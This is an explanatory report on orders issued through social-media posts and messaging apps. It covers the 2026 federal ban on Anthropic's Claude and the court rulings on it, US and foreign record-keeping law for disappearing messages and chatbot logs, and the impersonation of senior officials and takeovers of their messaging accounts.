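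Comey's lawyers cited the post as evidence that the prosecution was an act of revenge. Prosecutors replied that it showed only that Trump believed Comey had committed crimes. In November a judge dismissed both cases without having to decide whether the post was an order, because Halligan's appointment had been unlawful.

The answer may not have mattered much inside the Justice Department. A president can fire an attorney general at any time, and Trump had just shown how he would treat a prosecutor who disappointed him. When the writer can fire the reader, the lack of a phrase such as "I direct" is weak evidence that the message is only an opinion.

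### The ban on Anthropic's products

The fullest legal record of an order given by social-media post comes from a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Unless otherwise noted, this account relies on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration had renamed the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. The Pentagon objected to a private supplier limiting military operations beyond what the law requires.

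On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use a different law to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February.

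Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He wrote that he was "directing EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. He signed the post with his name and title.

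A little over an hour later, Hegseth used X to direct his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also wrote that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. He ended, "This decision is final." Neither he nor Trump cited a law.

The law that Hegseth later invoked is much narrower than his post. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive national-security computer systems. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law does not let him control contractors' unrelated business, so a company that used Claude to answer customers' questions could still sell boots to the army, which the post would have forbidden.

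### How the agencies responded

Unlike Dunford, civilian agencies did not wait for a signed order. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, told other agencies that it was suspending Anthropic's models on a shared AI platform. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff were told in internal messages to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "per POTUS". On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude. The following Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's message on X and announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

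Some agencies were more careful. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, but also asked staff to find out which work depended on Claude and what could replace it. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance is received".

Trump's post was easier to act on than his 2017 tweets because he named a company, an action and a date. Switching off an AI model is also simpler than discharging soldiers, and easier to undo. But the post was ambiguous about which agencies got the six-month phase-out. Trump gave it to agencies "like the Department of War" that were using Anthropic's products, which could mean any agency that used them. Several agencies cut off access at once, though the post may have allowed them six months.

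The Pentagon produced its paperwork after the announcement. On 2 March, one business day after the posts, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received a letter that day telling it of the designation, but did not see the determination or Michael's assessment until after it had sued.

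### "Absolutely no legal effect at all"

Anthropic sued on 9 March. At a hearing on 24 March, Judge Rita Lin asked a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, about the ban on contractors. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records his answers. Hamilton said he knew of no law that gave Hegseth the power to impose the ban. He agreed that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and did not reflect the department's immediate intentions. When Lin asked why Hegseth had published it, Hamilton said he did not know.

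Lin also asked whether the sentence beginning "effective immediately" was false. Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action* reports that Hamilton told her to read it with the sentence before it, in which Hegseth directed the department to make the formal designation. On this reading, the obligations came from the designation, and Hegseth had only announced that it was coming.

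Contractors could hardly have worked this out from the post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the government's measures, and large law firms told clients that worked for the government to review their use of Anthropic's products. Within days Anthropic had lost some customers, and other deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. The government also left contractors uncertain by refusing to accept a court order against the ban and saying it might still take action as needed.

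On 26 March, Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred agencies from carrying out either post or the formal designation, but left them free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without asking for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal while a related case went ahead in Washington.

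*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) is a live account of a second hearing, on 30 July. At the hearing, the government's lawyer still argued that only Hegseth's letter of 3 March, not the posts, should count as his action. The lawyer suggested that if the contractor ban was unclear, the court could ask Hegseth whether it existed. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the post was still online, where any contractor could read it.

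### The August judgment

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She judged the two posts in different ways.

Lin treated Trump's post as a real directive, and its form was hardly an issue. Government lawyers argued that the agencies were only doing "internal IT housekeeping" when they dropped Claude, but Lin pointed out that agency after agency had said it was carrying out the president's directive. She held that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies had issued final orders without legal authority. Five others, including the health and veterans' departments, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps.

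Anthropic also argued that Trump lacked the power to tell all agencies to stop using its products. It lost on this point because Lin found that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The directive therefore failed because of the reason for it and the way the government imposed it. It would presumably have failed even if Trump had signed the same words on White House paper.

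The contractor ban raised the opposite problem, since Hegseth had issued a clear command without the authority to do so. Courts can normally review an agency's action only once it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order it. Lin answered that if courts accepted this argument, they could never review the actions that most clearly exceed an official's powers. She also noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

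She found it a close call whether Hegseth's order to designate Anthropic was final on the day he posted it, but decided she did not need to settle the point. She considered the formal determination unlawful as well, partly because it looked like an attempt to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced. The speed of the later documents counted against the government in this case, whereas in 2017 the later memorandum had made a vague order workable.

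Wilczynski and Farrell (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that Lin's final order set aside the contractor ban and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive. The Ninth Circuit case was still open in October.

### The ruling in Washington

The government has done better in the related case. On 3 March Hegseth also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under that law, and in April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

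On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. Hegseth welcomed the result on X, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

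The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". That is very hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation, and a higher court may have to choose between them. But the Washington case concerned a signed determination under a named law, while the ban on contractors' other business was not based on any such document. The government had also already stopped defending that ban.

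### Why some posts took effect

| Post | Account | What happened next | What decided its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender service, 2017 | Trump's personal Twitter account | The military waited | A signed memorandum that was narrower than the tweets |
| Gallagher's pin, 2019 | Trump's personal Twitter account | The Navy secretary asked for a written order | A spoken order to the defence secretary |
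| Declassification, 2020 | Trump's personal Twitter account | The Justice Department denied there was an order | Trump's later account of what he meant |
| Prosecutions, 2025 | Trump's personal Truth Social account | Grand juries indicted two of the three people named | Trump's power over the prosecutors |
| Agencies' use of Claude, 2026 | Trump's personal Truth Social account | Agencies began cutting off access that day | Clear wording, until a court blocked it |
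| Contractors' dealings with Anthropic, 2026 | Hegseth's official X account | Contractors reviewed their ties to the company | Hegseth's lack of legal power |

Clear wording explains only part of the pattern. Trump was as clear about Gallagher's pin as he was about Claude, but Navy Secretary Spencer held out for a formal order, while the civilian agencies acted within hours. The agencies may have moved faster partly because officials had learned from the earlier cases. Whatever Esper's reasons for dismissing Spencer, a cautious official could conclude that asking the president for a formal order to back up a tweet was bad for a career.

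The government's later account of a post is not a reliable guide to its legal effect either, because its lawyers have chosen whichever reading helped their case. They told courts that the declassification tweets and Hegseth's contractor ban had no legal effect. But in Oregon in October 2025, they argued that a Truth Social post, in which Trump said he was directing Hegseth to send troops to "war ravaged Portland", was the formal finding a president needs before taking control of a state's National Guard. Judge Karin Immergut asked, "Really?" and wondered whether she should be relying on a social media post for that.

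Judges have been most sceptical when a post was used for something that requires precision. In August 2025 Trump demanded on Truth Social that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, resign, and linked to a news article about an allegation of mortgage fraud against her. Five days later he announced that he was removing her. The government needed to show that she had received notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it. Judge Jia Cobb doubted that Cook should have had to piece the case together from "a scattered assortment of social media posts and news articles".

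Officials are sometimes right to check a signed order, not just a post. In November 2020 the Pentagon received a memorandum, signed by Trump, that ordered all US troops out of Afghanistan by 15 January. The acting defence secretary and General Mark Milley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, went to the White House to ask about it. They found that the national security adviser had never seen the memorandum, which two people outside the normal process had drafted. The White House then withdrew it.

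Anderson advises service members who are unsure about a post to ask their commanding officers. Someone higher up can then find out whether the president meant it as an order, whom it covers and when it starts, while those below continue under the existing rules. In the Anthropic case, an agency head could have called the White House to ask about the six-month phase-out. The call would have delayed the agency by an afternoon at most, and Trump's post described no emergency that required it to stop using Claude that evening. Anyone giving an AI agent control of an agency's software would have to build in the step of asking.

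## Recovering records from private accounts

Hegseth's post about Anthropic was still online five months later, so lawyers could argue about its exact words. A private message is harder to examine because the government may never have had a copy, and the app may have deleted any other copies. The message can still be a public record under US law, but the law relies mostly on the people who sent it and their superiors to save it.

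### One message and a seven-day timer

Suppose a US federal agency handles the port payment. On 1 June an assistant secretary uses Signal on a private phone to tell the agency's finance director, "Stop Friday's payment to the port contractor." The chat deletes messages after seven days.

The order is a record because of its content. The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025), a memo issued a few weeks after the Yemen chat became public, confirms that this applies even to messages sent from a personal account on an outside app. Agencies can delete "transitory" messages, such as those arranging a meeting, once they no longer need them. The assistant secretary's message is not transitory, because it documents a decision and affects what the government owes a contractor. Officials may not assume that everything in a chat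 is transitory and have to judge each message before a timer deletes it.

The assistant secretary must copy an official account when sending the order, or forward a complete copy within 20 days, by 21 June. But Signal's timer starts for the sender as soon as the message is sent, so the assistant secretary's copy is deleted on 8 June, 13 days before the legal deadline. After that, the assistant secretary has nothing to forward. The deletion itself may also be unlawful, because agencies can destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

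The finance director's copy disappears seven days after the director reads it, though the director could save it with a screenshot. But the 20-day rule covers only officials who create or send a record. The National Archives also asks political appointees to forward work messages they receive on personal accounts. If the director answers "Done" from a private phone, that reply may be a new record with its own 20-day deadline.

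If neither of them saves the order and the agency finds out, it must report the loss to the government's chief records officer. Under section 3106 of the same part of the U.S. Code, the agency head must also notify the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, and ask the attorney general to start an action to recover the record. If the agency head fails to do this, the Archivist must ask the attorney general and notify Congress. By then, the only surviving copy may be a backup or a screenshot.

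Punishment also depends on people inside the executive branch. Under Title 44 of the U.S. Code, "the appropriate supervisor" determines whether an official broke the 20-day rule intentionally, and the assistant secretary's supervisor might be in the same chat. Deliberately destroying a federal record can be a crime, but the prosecutors answer to the attorney general.

### What private parties can sue for

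Journalists and watchdog groups often want these messages most, but they have little power to get them. Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, moved notes of his telephone calls out of the State Department and later donated them to the Library of Congress. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the federal records laws gave private parties no right to sue for the notes' return, and that the department had not withheld papers it no longer possessed.

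The D.C. Circuit held in *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991) that a private party can challenge an agency's record-keeping rules as inadequate, and can sue if the agency head or the Archivist fails to ask the attorney general to act. But it cannot sue to stop an official from deleting messages in breach of those rules. Midpage's digest of *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), the later lawsuit over the Yemen chat, lists both decisions among the main precedents.

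If the message still exists, someone can instead request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, requested the work emails of John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Holdren kept some of the office's correspondence on an account at a private research centre he had once directed. The office replied that the centre controlled the account.

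In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency could not refuse a records request merely because the emails were in a private account. The judges reasoned that a department head who left official files at his daughter's house could not claim that they were under her control. The agency still had no password to the account, though, so it had to get the emails from the officeholder.

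That December the same court decided *Judicial Watch v. Kerry*, in which two watchdog groups wanted the State Department to ask the attorney general for help recovering the rest of Hillary Clinton's emails. Judge James Boasberg had dismissed the case because the department had already obtained many of her emails. The appeals court reversed, since the law required a referral and the department had not shown that "shaking the tree harder" would produce nothing more. When the case came back, the government described how thoroughly the FBI had already searched, including with subpoenas. Boasberg dismissed the case again in 2017. This time the appeals court agreed, and the groups did not get the missing emails.

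State law can give requesters more access. In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that city employees' messages about public business can be public records even on their personal accounts. A resident, Ted Smith, had asked for messages about a downtown development from the private devices of the mayor, council members and their staff. The court considered a message's content, purpose and recipient, and whether the employee wrote it as part of the job. A message telling a spouse that a colleague is an idiot would probably not be a public record, but one telling a superior that the colleague is mismanaging a project might well be.

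The California court let cities rely on employees to search their own accounts and swear to what they found. This protects the employees' privacy, but it lets the people with the most reason to withhold records decide which ones to turn over, as happened when Clinton's lawyers chose which of her emails to return.

### The Yemen chat in court

American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued Hegseth and four other cabinet members in March 2025, when some of the chat had already disappeared. The group argued that officials broke the Federal Records Act by doing government business in self-deleting messages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *American Oversight v. Hegseth*.

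Goldberg had reported that Waltz set some messages to vanish after one week and others after four. By the time officials took screenshots of Hegseth's phone on 27 March, the debate before the strikes had disappeared from it. Bessent's switch to an eight-hour timer could not have erased the strike plans, because a new timer on Signal applies only to new messages. Anything members wrote about the leak after the switch would have disappeared within a day. A CIA official told the court in April that a screenshot from Ratcliffe's phone showed the chat's name and some notices about its settings, but no substantive messages.

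Boasberg, who was assigned the case, granted part of the group's request on 20 June 2025. According to American Oversight's *Court Orders Rubio to Refer Signalgate Record Violations to Attorney General Bondi*, he ordered the five officials to notify the acting Archivist of any Signal messages that might be records and were at risk of deletion. The acting Archivist then had to ask Attorney General Pam Bondi to protect the messages and tell Congress he had done so.

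The order required Marco Rubio to notify himself, because he was the acting Archivist as well as secretary of state, a defendant and a member of the chat.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boasberg did not order the government to recover messages that had already been deleted. He found that American Oversight had not shown that the agencies' record-keeping programmes were inadequate, or that a court could do anything about deleted messages. The ruling closely followed the claims that *Armstrong* allows. The group could force officials to start the referral process, but Bondi could still decide how to respond.

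The two sides in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* told the court in September 2025 that they might be able to settle (Karira, Tan and Mustafa, 2025). On 30 April 2026, five agencies filed further declarations (listed on American Oversight's page about the case), and the parties asked to end the lawsuit. The court dismissed it the next day "with prejudice", meaning that American Oversight cannot bring the same claims again (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat*, 2026). The best-known lawsuit over disappearing messages ended without a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law.

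### The November 2026 letters

Congress can apply pressure that private groups cannot. On 20 November 2026 Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, published letters to the Justice Department, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Bureau of Prisons. He told the agencies to preserve messages on outside apps and to investigate whether anyone had deleted records.

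According to the letter to the FBI that House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) released, Samuel Ramer, the FBI's general counsel, had used Signal to talk with Drew Lynch, an associate of Donald Trump Jr. They discussed an actual or possible investigation concerning a person wanted on health-care fraud charges, and their chat was set to delete messages after a week. Raskin asked the FBI to look for records improperly deleted since 20 January 2025, begin recovering them under section 3106, and reply by 3 December.

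Raskin wrote that Ramer appeared to have committed a felony. The timer alone does not prove that, because Ramer could have complied with the 20-day rule by forwarding the whole conversation to his FBI account in time. The letter does not say whether he did. If he didn't, he would find it hard to call the messages transitory, since they were about a federal investigation. The committee Democrats' press release, *Ranking Member Raskin Puts DOJ, FBI, DHS, ICE, and Bureau of Prisons* (2026), describes a likely violation, which is a slightly more cautious claim.

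The Justice Department replied that it "follows all legal requirements" for managing records of its official functions and decisions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (2026). That reply is too general to show what happened to Ramer's messages. Raskin could only ask as a member of the minority, but he is due to chair the committee in the new Congress, and a chairman can usually issue subpoenas.

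### The president's records

The Federal Records Act has never covered the president's own records. Presidents before Richard Nixon took their papers home as private property. After resigning, Nixon made an agreement that would have let him keep his records and eventually have the White House tapes destroyed. Congress seized the records and tapes in 1974, and in 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act, which makes the official records of later presidents, vice presidents and their staff public property from the moment they create them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that the government paid Nixon's estate $18 million because he still owned his papers when Congress took them.

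Presidents control their records while in office. They may destroy records that no longer have any value, but must first get the Archivist's written views, and must wait 60 days if the Archivist decides to consult Congress. The public can request most records five years after a president leaves office, though the president can restrict some kinds for up to 12 years. The 20-day rule for private accounts covers presidents and vice presidents themselves as well as their staff. But the Presidential Records Act has no equivalent of section 3106, so the Archivist has no duty to ask the attorney general to recover a missing presidential message.

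On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the whole act is unconstitutional and that President Trump need not obey it. It argued that the Constitution gives Congress no power over a president's papers, and noted that Congress had not regulated them for most of American history. The Supreme Court upheld the law on Nixon's papers in 1977, but the office thought that decision covered only an emergency and was wrong in any case.

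The office's best argument is historical, because the 1978 law broke with tradition. But Congress can change who owns property in the future without taking anything from anyone. The Congressional Research Service points out that the opinion did not address what may be the strongest basis for the act, Congress's express power to make rules for federal property.

The next day the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave staff new instructions. They still had to keep emails and documents, but they needed to save a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or action, or contained information found nowhere else. Warrington also encouraged them to copy any such information into an email or memorandum. Historians and watchdog groups, including American Oversight, sued.

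In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out that the instructions were circular. Once an aide had copied a text's information into an email, the aide could delete the text because it was no longer unique, so almost no texts would survive. A White House official testified in writing that texts from work phones went into an archive anyway. But Warrington had told staff to avoid personal devices "whenever possible", which implied that they would sometimes use them, and he had made no arrangement for saving messages sent on them.

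On 20 May Bates ruled that the act was probably constitutional and ordered White House staff to follow it while the case continued. The order does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance, as CBS News reported, since courts generally avoid giving a president orders about official duties. The government had conceded that records Trump created on a personal device would typically have historical value, and that White House systems would not save them automatically. An aide who receives a text from Trump has to keep it. When Trump texts a friend outside government about official business, he still has a duty to preserve the message, but Bates's order gives nobody a way to make him do so.

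The government appealed. At a hearing on 16 October, the D.C. Circuit's judges pressed the government's lawyer on what would limit a president's power over official papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Johnson (2026) notes in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* that the case could go to the Supreme Court. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December, so White House staff still have to comply with the act.

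### Texts in Brussels and London

The European Union's best-known case concerns texts that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, exchanged while the EU was buying Covid vaccines. Matina Stevi, a New York Times journalist, asked for the texts in 2022. The Commission said it had none.

The EU's General Court annulled that refusal on 14 May 2025. Judges normally accept an institution's statement that it has no such document, but von der Leyen and Bourla had both talked about the messages in interviews. The court therefore expected a credible explanation of why the Commission could not find them. The Commission had not made clear whether someone had deleted the texts, whether they had been deleted automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed her phone. It also had not plausibly explained why texts about such large purchases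 would contain nothing important enough to keep.

The court could make the Commission explain the loss of the texts, but it could not recover them. In July 2025 the Commission again refused to release them. It said that von der Leyen's chief of staff had looked at the messages in 2021 and decided that they only arranged calls, so nobody had registered them. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it against the messages and have to trust a close aide's memory.

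Britain's duty to save only "significant" information is narrower than the American one and easier to follow, but a minister who misjudges what is significant may leave no evidence of the mistake. In 2022, campaigners lost a High Court challenge to ministers' use of disappearing messages. The judges held that the Public Records Act 1958 did not require departments to keep every message, and that outsiders could not enforce the government's internal policies on messaging.

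British freedom-of-information law makes it a crime to delete information to keep it from someone who has requested it and is entitled to see it. But an auto-delete timer often erases a message before anyone knows to request it.

### Conversations with chatbots

Officials now also use commercial chatbots for work, and some governments have released the conversations. In March 2025 New Scientist obtained ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom-of-information request. His department released those he had held as a minister. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. Cities in Washington State later released thousands of pages of their employees' ChatGPT logs under the state's public-records law.

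These were decisions by public bodies, and no court had to rule on them. But they fit the usual test, which is whether someone was doing public work, whatever the software. The US definition of a record covers recorded information in any form, so a federal official who asks a chatbot to compare two contractors' bids has probably created a record if the answer helps the agency decide.

The 20-day rule is less likely to apply to chatbot conversations, because it covers messaging systems "used for purposes of communicating between individuals", and a chatbot is not an individual. An official who uses a private chatbot account may therefore have to preserve the conversation under the general records law, without having to forward it by a fixed date. Congress could easily close this gap. Chatbot conversations may be easier to recover than Signal messages, because the company that runs the chatbot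 usually stores them in a form it can read, at least until the user deletes them.

### Should some talk leave no record?

Defenders of unrecorded conversation worry most that advisers may soften or withhold advice they expect to see in the newspaper. The Trump administration made this argument against the Presidential Records Act. Bates answered that the records stay closed for at least five years after a president leaves office, and that former presidents can go to court to keep confidential advice secret. Twenty-five former national security officials, including two former CIA directors, told the appeals court that in their experience the act did not discourage frank advice, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026).

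Their testimony is useful but limited, because nobody can count the advice that people decided not to give. The officials also pointed to the harm in letting a departing president take records home. A memorandum of a president's call with a foreign leader may be the only American account of what the two promised each other, and without it the successor would have to rely on the foreign government's version.

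The law already lets advisers talk frankly in person or by phone, usually without anyone having to keep a transcript. But if one of them then sends a message confirming their decision, the National Archives does not allow the agency to treat that message as a transitory record.

Security, the other common defence, is a good reason to encrypt messages but a weaker one to delete them. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted apps. An official can send an encrypted message to a colleague and also send a copy to a government archive. A House committee made a similar point in 2017, when it wrote to agencies that the need for data security "does not justify circumventing" the laws on records, according to FedSmith's *House Committee Wants to Know if Federal Employees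 Are Skirting FOIA Laws* (2017).

The National Archives recommends tools that automatically capture messages from Signal and WhatsApp, but the resulting archives give hackers another target. Within days of the May 2025 memo, a hacker broke into TeleMessage, the company behind an archiving version of Signal that Waltz had recently been photographed using. Agencies therefore need to protect these archives at least as well as they protect their email. Deleting the messages would prevent their theft, but the next official would not have them when trying to find out why the port contractor was not paid.

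## Impersonation and compromised personal accounts

The person who receives an order has to decide whether it is real long before anyone looks for an archived copy. If the order to stop the port payment reaches the finance director over Signal, encryption makes it very unlikely that anyone changed the message on the way, but it doesn't show who was holding the phone or whether the account is the minister's.

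### What a recipient can tell

Signal users choose their own display names, so anyone can call an account "Minister for Transport", and a former minister can keep that name after a reshuffle.

A ministry's directory is better evidence because the ministry maintains it. Staff list the minister's official account next to the minister's title and update the entry when someone new takes over. The finance director can look up that entry without relying on anything in the message.

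Group chats are harder to check because every member, including one who shouldn't be there, can read everything. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint announcement by the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises users to check their groups regularly for duplicate or fake members. Recipients can also doubt a genuine message. Goldberg at first thought the Yemen chat was a hoax, according to AP's *Watch those texts!* (2025).

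### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025, someone opened a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used it to contact at least five people outside the State Department, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The department thought the impostor was using AI-generated voice and text to try to get information or access to accounts.

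The display name looked like an email address ending in .gov. Only US government bodies can use such addresses, so a recipient who knew this might have trusted the name more. But Signal users choose their own display names. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites an NBC News report that the email address did not work.

In Matthew Lee's *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (2025), an official describes the impersonation attempts as unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The department still warned every embassy and consulate on 3 July. It saw no direct threat to its own systems, but worried that an impostor who compromised a target could obtain information the department had shared with that person.

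Rubio suggested that this was not the first attempt. He said that within days of his taking office in January, foreign ministers had called the State Department "asking if I had just texted them", according to Psaledakis's *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*. The ministers were using second-channel confirmation, which means checking a message with its apparent sender by a separate, already trusted route before acting on it.

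Rubio added that he generally used official channels with foreign counterparts to avoid this problem. That is a sensible policy, but by June it was widely known that he had been in a Signal chat about air strikes, so a foreign minister had good reason to think that he might send a message on Signal.

Few recipients can easily check whether a message is authentic. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked the State Department whether it planned to adopt technical methods of authenticating its communications.

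### The false Susie Wiles

In the spring of 2025, senators, governors and business executives received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone but used a different number. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* reports that some people heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated. Some recipients at first thought the texts were official White House requests.

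One message asked for a list of people President Trump could pardon, according to Salon (2025). Recipients became suspicious when the impostor asked for a cash transfer, made grammatical mistakes and did not write like Wiles.

The people who believed the messages may not have been careless, since a chief of staff might well ask a politician for names to consider for pardons. She is much less likely to ask for cash, and an impostor who had made only plausible requests might have gone undetected for longer. Real ministers do, for example, send orders to stop a payment to a contractor.

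It is unclear how anyone got Wiles's contacts, though Trump told reporters that "they breached the phone". The list was valuable because it gave the impostor people to write to, many of whom would not have been surprised to hear from Wiles. The FBI later briefed congressional staff on securing their phones. Krebs on Security (2025) reports a senator's complaint that the bureau was not recommending stronger protections already built into most consumer devices.

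Someone impersonated Wiles again in 2026, in messages to Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister that July. Burnham exchanged a few messages with the impostor before he became suspicious and reported the exchange to the security authorities, according to The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026). A British official said the messages were insignificant, but neither government has published them. The British embassy in Washington then alerted the White House, which told NOTUS that the incident had nothing to do with the hacking of Wiles's devices (*UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*).

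Impostors can deceive senior officials without AI. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with someone pretending to be Armenia's prime minister, discussing Vladimir Putin and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. In 2024 David Cameron, then foreign secretary, had a video call with someone posing as a former president of Ukraine.

AI makes a familiar voice weaker evidence of identity. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces impersonations of American officials back to at least 2023. The impostors usually began with a text message and quickly asked to move to an encrypted app. Some offered a meeting with the president or asked about trade negotiations, and others wanted money or identity documents. The FBI warned that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one.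 It advised recipients to find the official's number independently and call it.

### Real accounts in the wrong hands

An impostor with a new account has no shared history with the recipient, but someone who takes over a minister's real account has the right phone number and a place in the minister's chat groups, and may be able to read years of old messages. The FBI pointed out in May 2025 that intruders could use one official's personal or official account to target other officials.

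By March 2026, hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of messaging accounts around the world, according to the FBI and CISA. Their targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, politicians and journalists. They typically posed as the app's support staff and tricked people into giving them access. They could then read messages, see contacts and write to others as the victim, all without breaking the apps' encryption.

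Three months later, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) attributed the campaign partly to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The hackers had also begun trying to get into victims' backups, which could expose old conversations.

Experienced people fell for these tricks, including Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service (Bernhard, 2026, *Signal Phishing Attack*). In late November, *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) described new phishing attempts against French and German journalists and another method that had again reached the German parliament.

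Euronews' *State actors 'tried to hack EU officials' messaging apps'* (2026) reported in August that European Union officials were targets too. In July, the EU's cybersecurity service had told national governments that attempts to take over senior officials' accounts were among the year's main threats. Earlier in 2026, the European Commission had ordered some of its most senior officials to close a Signal group because it feared a hack, according to InternetUA's *Хакери атакували високопосадовців ЄС через WhatsApp* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting.

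A stolen account makes impersonation easier, as one attack that autumn shows. On 17 November, hackers used another European reporter's stolen account to send three Le Monde journalists Signal invitations to a video conference about talks between Kyiv and Moscow. InternetUA's *Пов'язані з ФСБ хакери атакують акаунти європейських журналістів і політиків* (2026) relays Le Monde's report on the campaign, in which the hackers also targeted a French member of parliament and broke into the account of a cybersecurity company's chief executive.

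If an intruder sent an order from a stolen account, a finance director or AI agent that checked only the sender's account would find nothing wrong. A question sent in the same chat would reach the intruder, as Clinton's reply to a suspicious email in 2011 might have. The FBI and CISA recommend contacting the sender by another means.

Starting in April 2025, a group that security companies linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service tried to get lasting access to the personal Gmail accounts of former State Department officials and others. CBS News reports that the hackers posed as a State Department official who did not exist. A target could have discovered this by asking the department whether the official worked there.

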